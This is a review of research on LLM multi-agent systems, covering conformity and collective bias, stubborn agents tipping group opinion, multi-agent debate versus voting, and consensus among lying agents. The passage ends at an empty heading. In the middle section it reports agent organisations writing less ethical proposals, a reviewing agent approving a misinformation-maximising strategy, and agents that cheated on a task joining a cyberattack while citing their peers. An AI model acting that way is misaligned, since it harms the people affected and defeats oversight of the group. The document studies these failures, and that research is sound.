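In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026, first released in October 2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words in every memory state an agent could be in. With a memory of five encounters, there are 1,365 such states. The researchers then used this record to simulate groups too large to run with real models. The simulations closely matched direct runs. It is therefore possible to predict what a group will do from a complete record of how one agent responds, but not from the agent's first choice.

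They tested four models on eleven pairs of socially loaded words and found that coordination could do three things to an individual preference:

- It could amplify it. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them settled on "Mexican" more reliably than the lean alone would suggest.
- It could create one. GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
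- It could overturn one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The direction of the bias also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although the single agents had nearly identical preferences.

Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the results were:

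| Agents in the group | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, a couple of lucky matches can fill every agent's memory with either word before the models' uneven responses have much effect. In a group of a thousand, lucky matches in different pairs tend to cancel out, and the uneven responses decide which word wins. Above a certain size, every group that settles on a word settles on the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Someone who tests ten agents could easily conclude that either word could win, when the outcome is practically fixed for the thousand they plan to run.

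### Majorities and tipping points

The naming game rewards agents for matching, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that such rewards were already known to produce conventions. But rewards do not seem to be essential, since 24 GPT-4o agents in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) moved towards a shared label without any.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, also used no rewards. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as gun control versus gun rights and cats versus dogs. In a group of 50 agents, the software repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and prompted it to choose between the two. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

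Let *m* be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to +1 when everyone holds the first. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}.

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1. In this formula, *h* is the model's intrinsic preference, not the history it stood for earlier, and β is the strength of the model's pull towards the majority (unrelated to the β for spreading errors). If, for example, β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group holds the second opinion. A group that starts balanced will drift to the opinion its members prefer, but one that starts near the opposite consensus will stay there.

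A group can get stuck in this way only if β is above 1 and the preference is weaker than

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27. The formulas come from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up and an outside field favours one direction. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the less preferred side. The boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. Groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the less preferred side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

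The same model predicts how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, are needed to change a group's opinion. 15 stubborn agents are enough to push 50 others away from the opinion they prefer when β = 2 and *h* = 0.1. If the stubborn agents then leave, the others keep the new opinion because they reinforce it in one another. Anyone who planted such agents without permission would be interfering with the group.

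De Marzo and colleagues saw this happen on gender self-identification versus biological sex classification, but they used a large minority, with 35 stubborn agents tipping 50 others. They report that fewer than 10% sufficed "in some cases", for opinion pairs well inside the region where groups can get stuck. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the models' preference was strong enough to bring the group back.

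Results from the naming game are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) looked for the smallest committed minority that could overturn an established word. In human groups, it is 21% to 25% of members. Of the seven models for which the researchers could estimate a figure, two needed 20% and five needed 30% or more. For two other models, no minority they tried was large enough.

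It is unclear whether larger groups of agents are easier to trap. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the pull of the majority weakens as a group grows. In the 2026 tests, which used groups of 20 to 500 agents, the pull held steady or rose slightly with group size, while the intrinsic preference tended to weaken.

### From games to working systems

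These games leave out most of the information a working agent has. The agents in the opinion experiment saw only a list of opinions, so following the majority was one of the few sensible things they could do, whereas an agent in a bank has a payslip to read. In both sets of experiments, "misaligned" meant only that the group departed from its members' initial preference. A group that settles on dogs over cats, for example, has not violated anyone's values. All members also ran on the same model. De Marzo and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could move an opinion pair from one side of the boundary to the other.

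The games therefore suggest that in deployed systems, good behaviour by a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group. They are a poor guide to how strongly a particular system will be biased, or in which direction. Deployed systems probably resemble the games most when fitting in has real value and the alternatives are hard to compare. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient design because it is already common in the code.

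Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested agents on more realistic work. They compared single agents with organisations of agents that ran on the same model and had different roles but a common goal. In ten tasks, based on cases where US regulators had alleged unlawful conduct, the agents wrote proposals for business clients. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. In the other two, the agents built software to recommend news or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

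Another model graded the proposals for business value and for adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused the task more often, which earned them a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from organisations, also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals on a scale from 0 to 1.

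Conformity was only part of the reason. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, seldom considered the ethics of the whole proposal, whereas a single agent could see all of it. Some agents did object, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agents that had carried on produced the final proposal. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal anyway.

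The result does not hold for every model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in both the consulting tasks, where it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sepsis task. In the news task, the gap stayed as large as before, although both the single agents and the organisations behaved better. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. Better training of single agents can evidently carry over to groups, but finding out whether it has requires testing the group.

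There is still little evidence from real incidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI agents in which one agent, in its written reasoning, cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. That looks like the conformity in the experiments. But the agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so it is hard to tell how much their peers' example changed what they did.

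## Does debate bring language models closer to the right answer?

Agents that read one another's work can pass on mistakes and turn a slight preference into a convention. Multi-agent debate uses this influence on purpose. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and the designer hopes that sound reasoning will persuade the agents that started out wrong. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard version, Society of Minds, in 2023, and many variants have followed. Researchers call the participants agents, though most are language models without tools.

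### The standard protocol

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a typical form of the procedure with three agents:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasons, without seeing the others' work.
2. The software sends each agent the question again, along with its own last response and those of the other agents, and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise at once, so none sees a peer's new answer until the next round.
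3. After a fixed number of such rounds (two here, up to five in other studies), the software takes the most common final answer.

In sparse debate, each agent reads only some of its peers' responses. In centralised debate, one agent collects the responses and writes the updated answer. Some versions replace the final vote with a judge.

The hope that debate improves answers comes partly from research on people. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which groups that discussed a problem pooled information and caught one another's mistakes. Checking an argument is also often easier than finding one, so an agent that made a mistake might notice it when reading a correct solution.

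This kind of debate differs from an older proposal in which models argue opposite sides before a judge who could not work out the answer alone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, calls the older kind "debate for oversight". Evidence about one kind doesn't settle whether the other works.

A debating group might do better than a single agent because its members exchanged arguments, or only because the standard protocol ends in a vote, and five answers are more reliable than one. To isolate the effect of the exchange, researchers compare the final vote with a vote on the answers the agents gave before reading each other's.

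### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison and also proved a theorem about it. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers α, one for each possible answer, which act like counts of evidence. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. (A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about probabilities that must add up to 1.) Over both draws, the chance of giving the right answer is

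*p* = α₁/(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K),

where *K* is the number of possible answers and answer 1 is the right one. This *p* is the agent's belief in the right answer.

After reading the group's answers, including its own, the agent adds them to its counts:

α(*t*) = α(*t* − 1) + *c*(*t*).

Here *c*(*t*) is the number of those answers that gave each option. This follows from Bayes' rule if each answer is a separate piece of evidence.

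Suppose the counts add up to *S*, so that the right answer's share of them is *pS*. If the agent reads *n* answers and each is right with probability *p*, it should expect *np* right ones. Its expected new belief is therefore

(*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Here, the value is the models' belief in the right answer. A particular debate may strengthen or weaken that belief, but debate does not change it on average.

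For example, take five identical agents choosing between two answers, each with α = (3, 2). Each believes the right answer at 0.6, and a vote before any debate is right 68.3% of the time. What happens next depends on how many of the first answers were right:

| Right answers at first | Chance of this | New belief in the right answer | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
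| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |

The average new belief, weighted by the probability of each row, is still 0.6. But the vote's accuracy falls to 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after a second. These figures assume that agents draw their new answers independently after updating. The vote gets worse because all five agents have read the same five answers and are more likely to be wrong together, which lowers the effective number of independent voices.

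The round of debate also requires five extra answers. A vote among nine agents that don't communicate would require only four extra and would be right 73.3% of the time.

In this model, debate helps a little, but only when the agents are more likely to be wrong than right. With α = (2, 3), a vote is right 31.7% of the time before debate and 33.3% after one round. This happens because voting magnifies whichever answer is more popular, and debate slightly weakens that effect.

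### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents linked in a line or a ring can fail it, because they read different answers and their beliefs diverge. Agents that run on different models can also fail it, although the group's belief, with all counts added together, may still be a martingale.

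A stronger assumption is that an agent updates only on how many peers gave each answer and ignores their reasoning, so a careful proof counts the same as a lucky guess. The theorem therefore shows what would happen if models treated one another's responses as votes, but it can't show that exchanging reasons is useless. Only experiments can show how closely real models match this assumption.

Choi and colleagues found that debates come fairly close to behaving like a martingale. In one test they reran single rounds of a sparse debate five times from the same starting answers, and the agents' average accuracy moved by at most 2.3 percentage points. Longer debates fit the pattern less well. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy changed by no more than about a point between the first and fifth rounds on four of seven tests, but it fell by 4 to 9 points on the other three, including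 from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A martingale should not drift steadily downwards, so something seems to have pulled the agents towards wrong answers in those debates.

### Debate compared with voting

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues gave five copies of a model seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense, plausible sentence endings and judgements about which of two chatbot replies was better. They tried ordinary, sparse and centralised debate, each with two, three and five rounds. The average accuracy was:

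| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate variants | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The results varied by test. With Qwen, voting led on average because of arithmetic and school mathematics. In arithmetic it scored 99%, while the best debate variant scored 84%. On each of the other five tests, at least one debate variant beat voting by 1 to 3 points. This is weak evidence for debate, because the best of nine variants will often come out ahead by luck on tests of 126 to 300 questions. With Llama, voting won five of the seven tests.

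Choi and colleagues also found a simple reason why earlier studies had favoured debate. Those studies used a rule to extract final answers from the agents' text, and it often missed correct ones. Under that rule, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When the researchers told agents to put their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Weak comparisons also seem to have made debate look better than it is. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, giving 36 settings per method. They allowed every method about six calls to the model. The main baseline was one agent told to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Society of Minds, one of the debate methods, did significantly better than this baseline in five settings and worse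 in 15. The most successful of the other four methods also beat the baseline in five settings, and one beat it in none.

Asking a single model repeatedly and taking its most common answer did better still. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, this beat all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible. In 34 of 45 comparisons with the same model, the debate methods did beat a single agent told to answer without working through the problem. Many early papers had used that baseline, so their results were real but provided little evidence about the value of debate.

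One of the clearest gains for a debate method came on a programming test, where AgentVerse scored 85.6% and step-by-step prompting scored 78.0%. But AgentVerse also runs the code and checks the result, which gives the agents new information about which answer works that discussion alone can't provide.

### When agents abandon correct answers

Wynn and colleagues tested groups whose members differ in ability. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and compared each group's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated the experiment five times.

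All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after debating. Seven did worse on a broad test of knowledge, and four did worse on school mathematics. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, and the scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on every test, much as the theorem would predict. The large drops were in groups that included Mistral. One Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on the knowledge test, and two Llamas with one Mistral fell from 58.2% to 50.2% on common sense.

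The counting model explains part of this. Suppose a strong agent's belief in the right answer is 0.8, two weak agents' beliefs are 0.4, and each agent's counts add up to 5. After one round, the strong agent's expected belief falls to 0.7 and each weak agent's rises to 0.45. The round has made the best agent worse without raising the group's average.

Wynn and colleagues found a further reason in the transcripts. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a peer's flawed reasoning, and tended to agree with a bad argument instead of challenging it. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" without warning that the advice might be wrong.

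Mixing different models sometimes improves debate. Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick a model at random from a varied set, and all five debate methods improved. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, a group of one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral agent also gained 5.6 points on the knowledge test. Perhaps variety helps when the models' knowledge differs, and hurts when one model is worse and the others can't detect that.

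### Shared misconceptions

In 2024, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu published a theory of how debate can go wrong. They treated debate as a form of Bayesian inference, in which an agent takes each answer it reads as further evidence about the question. When most agents give the same answer, the accumulated evidence leads the minority to adopt it, whether or not it is right. According to Wynn and colleagues, Estornell and Liu called this a "tyranny of the majority".

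The two theories are compatible. The martingale result averages over all debates, including those that start well, while Estornell and Liu describe what happens once a majority has formed. If the models learned the same misconception in training, that majority will often be wrong from the start, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, found that voting does even worse than debate where misconceptions are common. They selected questions from six benchmarks that a single agent consistently got wrong. A vote among five agents was right on 14.0% of these, and three kinds of debate were right on about 22%.

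Their conclusion that debate is indispensable on hard questions goes too far. The questions were chosen because the usual answer is wrong, so almost anything that makes agents change their answers will raise the score. Changing answers would lower accuracy on questions where the usual answer is right, but the test left those out. Someone using the system doesn't know in advance which kind of question they are asking.

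### Starting with more varied answers

Several research groups have tried to improve debate by breaking one of the theorem's assumptions. Choi and colleagues first measured how much there was to gain. When they froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, average accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires already knowing the right answer. A realistic substitute, in which agents keep an answer if it matches the majority or sometimes switch to the majority's answer, reached about 76%, better than ordinary debate but just below the plain vote.

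Zhu and colleagues sample ten answers and open the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The opening answers are then no longer ordinary draws from the agents' beliefs, but the agents still update their beliefs in the same way, so what follows is still a martingale. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B.

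The proof that choosing varied starting answers helps assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers, which isn't obvious. Suppose seven of the ten sampled answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. The most varied set of five contains all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so agents that only counted answers would be pushed away from the right answer. The method can help only if agents recognise a good answer. It beat voting on four of six benchmarks with each model and did worse on the other two.

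### Giving some answers more weight

Zhu and colleagues' second method weights answers by confidence instead of counting them equally. Each agent gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the other agents take that score into account. If two agents give the right answer with confidence 8 and three give a wrong one with confidence 4, the right answer outweighs the wrong one 16 to 12, even though fewer agents chose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round when more confident answers are more likely to be right.

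Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained their models with rewards for giving accurate confidence scores and for answering correctly after reading other agents' answers. With this training and the varied starting answers, debate scored 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points higher than voting across all six benchmarks and both models.

It's less clear that confidence caused the improvement. The voting baseline used untrained models, and four of the six benchmarks also supplied training questions. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the researchers had kept out of training. Llama's score rose from 29.0% with voting to 35.2%, but a version trained only to choose the best answer, with no reward for accurate confidence, reached 35.0%.

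AceMAD, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, also gives agents unequal weights, but bases them on how well each agent predicts the others. Before seeing its peers' new arguments, an agent privately states its own belief and its forecast of their average belief. Its score is

*S* = 1 − ‖forecast − actual average‖²,

a version of the Brier score, which rewards accurate forecasts. The software then multiplies the agent's weight by exp(η*S*), where η sets how fast weights change, and squares the weights in the final tally.

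The rationale is that someone who sees through a trick question often knows that others will fall for it, while those who fall for it expect everyone to agree with them. Suppose four agents assign the right answer a probability of 0.1, one assigns it 0.9, and all five forecast that their peers will average 0.1. The lone agent's forecast is exactly right, so it scores 1. Each of the other four has peers who average 0.3, so it scores 0.92. The lone agent gains influence every round, but with η = 1 and no change in beliefs, it would need nine rounds to outweigh the rest.

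By the same calculation, the dissenter would gain influence just as fast if it were wrong and the other four agents were right. AceMAD therefore works only if agents that expect to be outnumbered are usually right, which is plausible for trick questions but doubtful for questions in general.

Liu and colleagues tested the method only on hard questions they had selected. With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, it averaged 43.3%, compared with 29.6% for the best ordinary debate. The paper prints the method's average as 49.9%, but that doesn't match the six scores it reports. A version that weighted agents by their stated beliefs, without the forecasts, averaged 34.0%, so the forecasts seem to help.

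Part of the overall gain may come from the group's setup, because the researchers configured most agents to reproduce common misconceptions and a minority to think critically and explore unusual answers. The results were also erratic with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, where AceMAD averaged 62.7% with two rounds but only 53.0% with five, about the same as a single agent at 52.8%.

A simpler way to make agents unequal is to appoint a leader. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a 2026 paper, one agent keeps control of the answer while the others only send it criticism. This breaks the symmetry the theorem relies on, but makes the leader's judgement matter more.

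### Training models to judge arguments

The remaining assumption is that agents count answers without assessing them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for the agent's own assessment:

α(*t*) = α(*t* − 1) + *g*(*t* − 1) + *wc*(*t*).

Here *g* is the evidence the agent adds after examining the arguments, and *w* is the weight it gives to the count. If *g* favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, the expected belief rises.

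For the earlier agents with α = (3, 2), let *w* = 1 and suppose an agent's own assessment adds four units of evidence for the right answer and one for the wrong one. At its existing belief of 0.6, those five units would have split three to two, so the assessment gives the right answer an advantage of one unit. The expected belief rises from 0.6 to 10/15, or about 0.67. The same advantage in the next round would raise it only to about 0.71, because the new evidence joins a larger total. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. This would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

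To strengthen that assessment, the researchers trained models on their own disagreements. A model answers a mathematics problem several times, receives two of those answers, and earns a reward if its next answer is correct. In the more successful version, it receives its most common and second most common answers, in random order.

The researchers then ran debates among five agents for one round on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy after debate rose from 53.6% for a model with ordinary training to 61.6% with the new training. Ordinary training had left debate 0.6 points behind a vote on the first answers, and the new training put it 4.9 points ahead. The advantage over voting was 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for one with 3 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of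 its size.)

This is better evidence for debate than most, because the vote used the same trained model. But five agents that answer and then revise produce ten answers, and the vote used only five, so a vote over ten would have been the fair comparison. A vote over up to 32 answers per problem from the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0%, above the debate's 61.6%. The training also relied on problems whose answers a program could check, and a bank can't easily automate that check for a loan decision.

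### Do the findings hold for current models?

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024, and the results from the main exceptions are mixed. Choi and colleagues found almost no difference between voting and the best debate with Qwen2.5-32B on two tests and with GPT-4 on four. *L-MAD*, a 2026 study of legal reasoning, found that the better method depended on model size. With models of about 8 billion parameters, keeping the agents' reasoning separate and taking a vote worked better, because agents that had to reach a consensus often adopted the first or dominant argument uncritically. With models of 30 billion or more, consensus generally did better, apparently because the agents could find and correct errors in one another's arguments.

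Later studies have moved only partly to newer models. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (October 2026) ran its main debates on Qwen3-30B. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (November 2026) used GPT-5-mini and three models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Qian tested recent models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but on 50 opinion questions without right answers. Groups of two or three models debated political and social issues, and each model's first and last choices matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The amount of agreement they expressed changed much more, depending on whether they were told to be friendly or hostile. At least 70.7% of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with at most 19.3% under hostile ones. If newer models hold on to factual answers as firmly, debate will seldom change their answers, right or wrong,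 and the final vote will look much like the first. But they may be easier to persuade on factual questions, where a peer can point to a specific error.

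## Why do debating agents sometimes fail to agree at all?

The standard debate ends in a vote, so it returns an answer even if the agents still disagree after the last round. Some tasks require all the agents to agree. For example, agents that are about to edit the same program must work from one plan, and a plan that two of them support is of little use if the third starts on another. Agreement is also separate from accuracy, because a debate that leaves expected accuracy unchanged, as the martingale theorem predicts, can still succeed or fail at bringing the agents to a common answer.

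### The consensus problem

Since long before language models, computer scientists have studied the consensus problem, which is how several computers that communicate only by messages can settle on one value. A solution must ensure that members never settle on different values and that every working member eventually settles on one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because members who never decide can't contradict each other, and members who each keep their own value finish at once. A further condition, called validity, requires that a working member proposed the chosen value, which rules out tricks such as always choosing zero.

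The problem gets harder if some members are Byzantine, which means that they may behave arbitrarily, including by lying or sending different messages to different members. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, showed that a group of *N* members can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

Three agents can't be sure of agreeing if one of them lies. Suppose agent A sends a decision to B and C. B hears "approve" from A, but C reports that A told it "reject". Either C is lying or A sent two different messages, and B can't tell which because it sees the same messages in both cases. B has to follow A, in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, C has to follow whatever A told it. So if A is the liar, B approves and C rejects.

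A fourth agent, D, solves this. A sends its decision to the other three, each of them passes on what it heard, and each then follows the majority of the three reports it holds:

- If A is honest and D lies, B and C each hold two reports of "approve" and one of "reject", so both approve.
- If A lies, telling B and C "approve" and D "reject", the other three pass this on truthfully. All three hold the same reports and reach the same decision.

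The agents combine their opinions by taking turns as the sender and applying the same rule to the resulting list. The procedure assumes that messages arrive intact, that receivers know who sent them and that a missing message can be detected. If agents can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, the bound on the number of liars disappears, because a liar can no longer misreport what another agent said.

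### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement without being given such a procedure. Each honest agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

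When no agent lies, an ordinary program could reach agreement in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The AI agents succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Those using Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, compared with 15.8% for those using the smaller Qwen3-8B. Larger groups did worse, with groups of four succeeding in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%.

Warning Qwen3-14B agents about possible malicious agents made them succeed less often, even though the group had none. When the agents were told that everyone was honest, 75.4% of runs succeeded. When they were told that the group might contain malicious agents, success fell to 59.1% and agreement took about twice as long.

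Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real liars to a group of eight honest agents. The liars could not send different messages to different agents, which is what makes the Byzantine problem hard, and with up to three liars the group was large enough to satisfy the bound. Even so, a single liar made the success rate collapse. Most failures happened because the group ran out of rounds, and groups seldom stopped on conflicting or invalid numbers.

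The instructions may be part of the cause. Honest agents were told in one line that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which a single liar can prevent forever. The honest agents probably kept voting to continue because they saw a dissenter and couldn't tell whether it was a liar or an honest agent that hadn't yet agreed. The liar's vote alone couldn't have kept the game going, since the other eight of the nine agents were more than the two-thirds needed to end it. Groups in the naming game did settle on a shared word, but no agent there had to recognise that the group had finished.

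Results on other tasks vary with the model. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to decide which of them would take a disputed goal. One round settled over 90% of the conflicts with five of the seven models tested, but only 70.7% and 60.6% with the two Llama models. Most of these conflicts involved only two agents, which makes agreement easier.

### Adding a classical algorithm

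In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and a varying number of liars. The bound holds for up to seven liars in such a group, but agreement broke down much earlier. In one set of experiments, with ten runs per setting, the honest agents agreed on a number in seven runs with no liars, one run with two liars and three runs with four. With six liars they failed every time, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

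These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some procedure works. The researchers had told the agents to move towards the bulk of the proposals, and each agent interpreted that differently. So the researchers added part of a classical procedure. Software removed the *B* lowest and *B* highest proposals before an agent saw them. If four agents propose 20, 22, 25 and 50 and one of them may be lying, each agent sees only 22 and 25. A liar's number can pass this filter only if it is within the range of the honest proposals, so the liars can't move the group outside that range.

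With the filter, the honest agents agreed in close to 100% of runs, including those where the software expected six liars and there were fewer or none. In the runs with no liars, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%, so it must help in some way besides removing lies. It probably does so by reducing 15 proposals to the few in the middle, which leaves the agents less to disagree about.

The filter in this experiment removed the liars' proposals almost automatically, because the liars had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the range and did not know about the filter. A liar that proposed plausible numbers could get past it. The method also needs values that can be ranked from lowest to highest, which competing plans for a program cannot be. When agents only need to agree on a single number, letting the software take the middle proposal, without involving the language models,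 would be simpler.

### Agreement that dissolves

Classical protocols rely on members keeping a value once they have accepted it, whereas agents in a debate are expected to reconsider. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the example of three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. The right answer is 13, so a system that stopped at the first majority would return the wrong one. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one of the first two finds its mistake and switches, which makes 13 the majority answer.

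The Aegean protocol therefore ends a debate only when at least α agents have given the same answer in β consecutive rounds. With three agents, α and β are normally both 2. In the example, the majority for 17 starts the count of rounds at one, the majority for 13 resets it to one, and a second consecutive majority for 13 ends the debate.

On school mathematics, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, and waiting for a second round gave about 98%. Longer waits did not improve accuracy further, but the time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds with β = 1 to 9.7 seconds with β = 4.

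Once enough agents agree, Aegean cancels those still working, which also saves time. This matters because the slowest of three commercial models took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest, depending on the test. Compared with debates that waited for every agent, Aegean cut token use by more than three quarters on school mathematics but by only 12% on olympiad problems, where agreement came late. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of theirs.

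Ruan and colleagues prove that answers in their protocol, Aegean, never get worse from round to round, but the proof assumes that an agent always produces something at least as good as the best answer it reads. Wynn and colleagues show that this assumption can fail, since agents in their debates gave up correct answers. It also failed in Aegean's own tests, where a weaker model scored 54.4% on competition problems after reading solutions from a model that scored 70%, so it must have missed some of the correct answers it read. The protocol also tolerates agents that crash, but not agents that lie.

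### Does it matter who talks to whom?

Many classical models of agreement assume that each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. An average can't lie outside the range of the opinions being averaged, so the gap between the most extreme agents never widens. The gap closes faster in a better-connected network.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters each saw a statement, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, along with a probability the model had supposedly given earlier and one from a peer. Each model then gave a new probability. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new probabilities lay outside the range between the two earlier ones. Some of this was drift that occurred even without a peer. But when the two opinions were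 far apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's.

Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds in four arrangements: all linked to one another, in a ring, around a central agent, and in a network of mostly local links. The gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds. Changing the arrangement moved a group's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents on 27 networks, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the group's final average belief.

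Agents that never changed their minds mattered more. When Dhayalkar fixed 10% of the simulated agents at a belief of 0.95, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for one model and from 100% to 83.3% for another. The average belief barely moved. The measure of agreement may exaggerate this effect. A run counted as agreement only if the standard deviation of beliefs was below 0.12. If that calculation included the fixed agents, a run could fail the test even when all the other agents agreed. With a tenth of the group at 0.95 and everyone else at exactly 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 0.26.

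The title's claim is too broad in any case. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the sparsest networks slowed agreement in the naming game by up to twelve times. In some cases, though, groups that had failed to agree when any agent could meet any other did agree on a sparse network. Dhayalkar looked mainly at where beliefs ended up, while Passaro and colleagues looked at whether a group settled and how long it took, so a designer worried about delay should still consider which agents talk to each other.

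### Choosing when to stop

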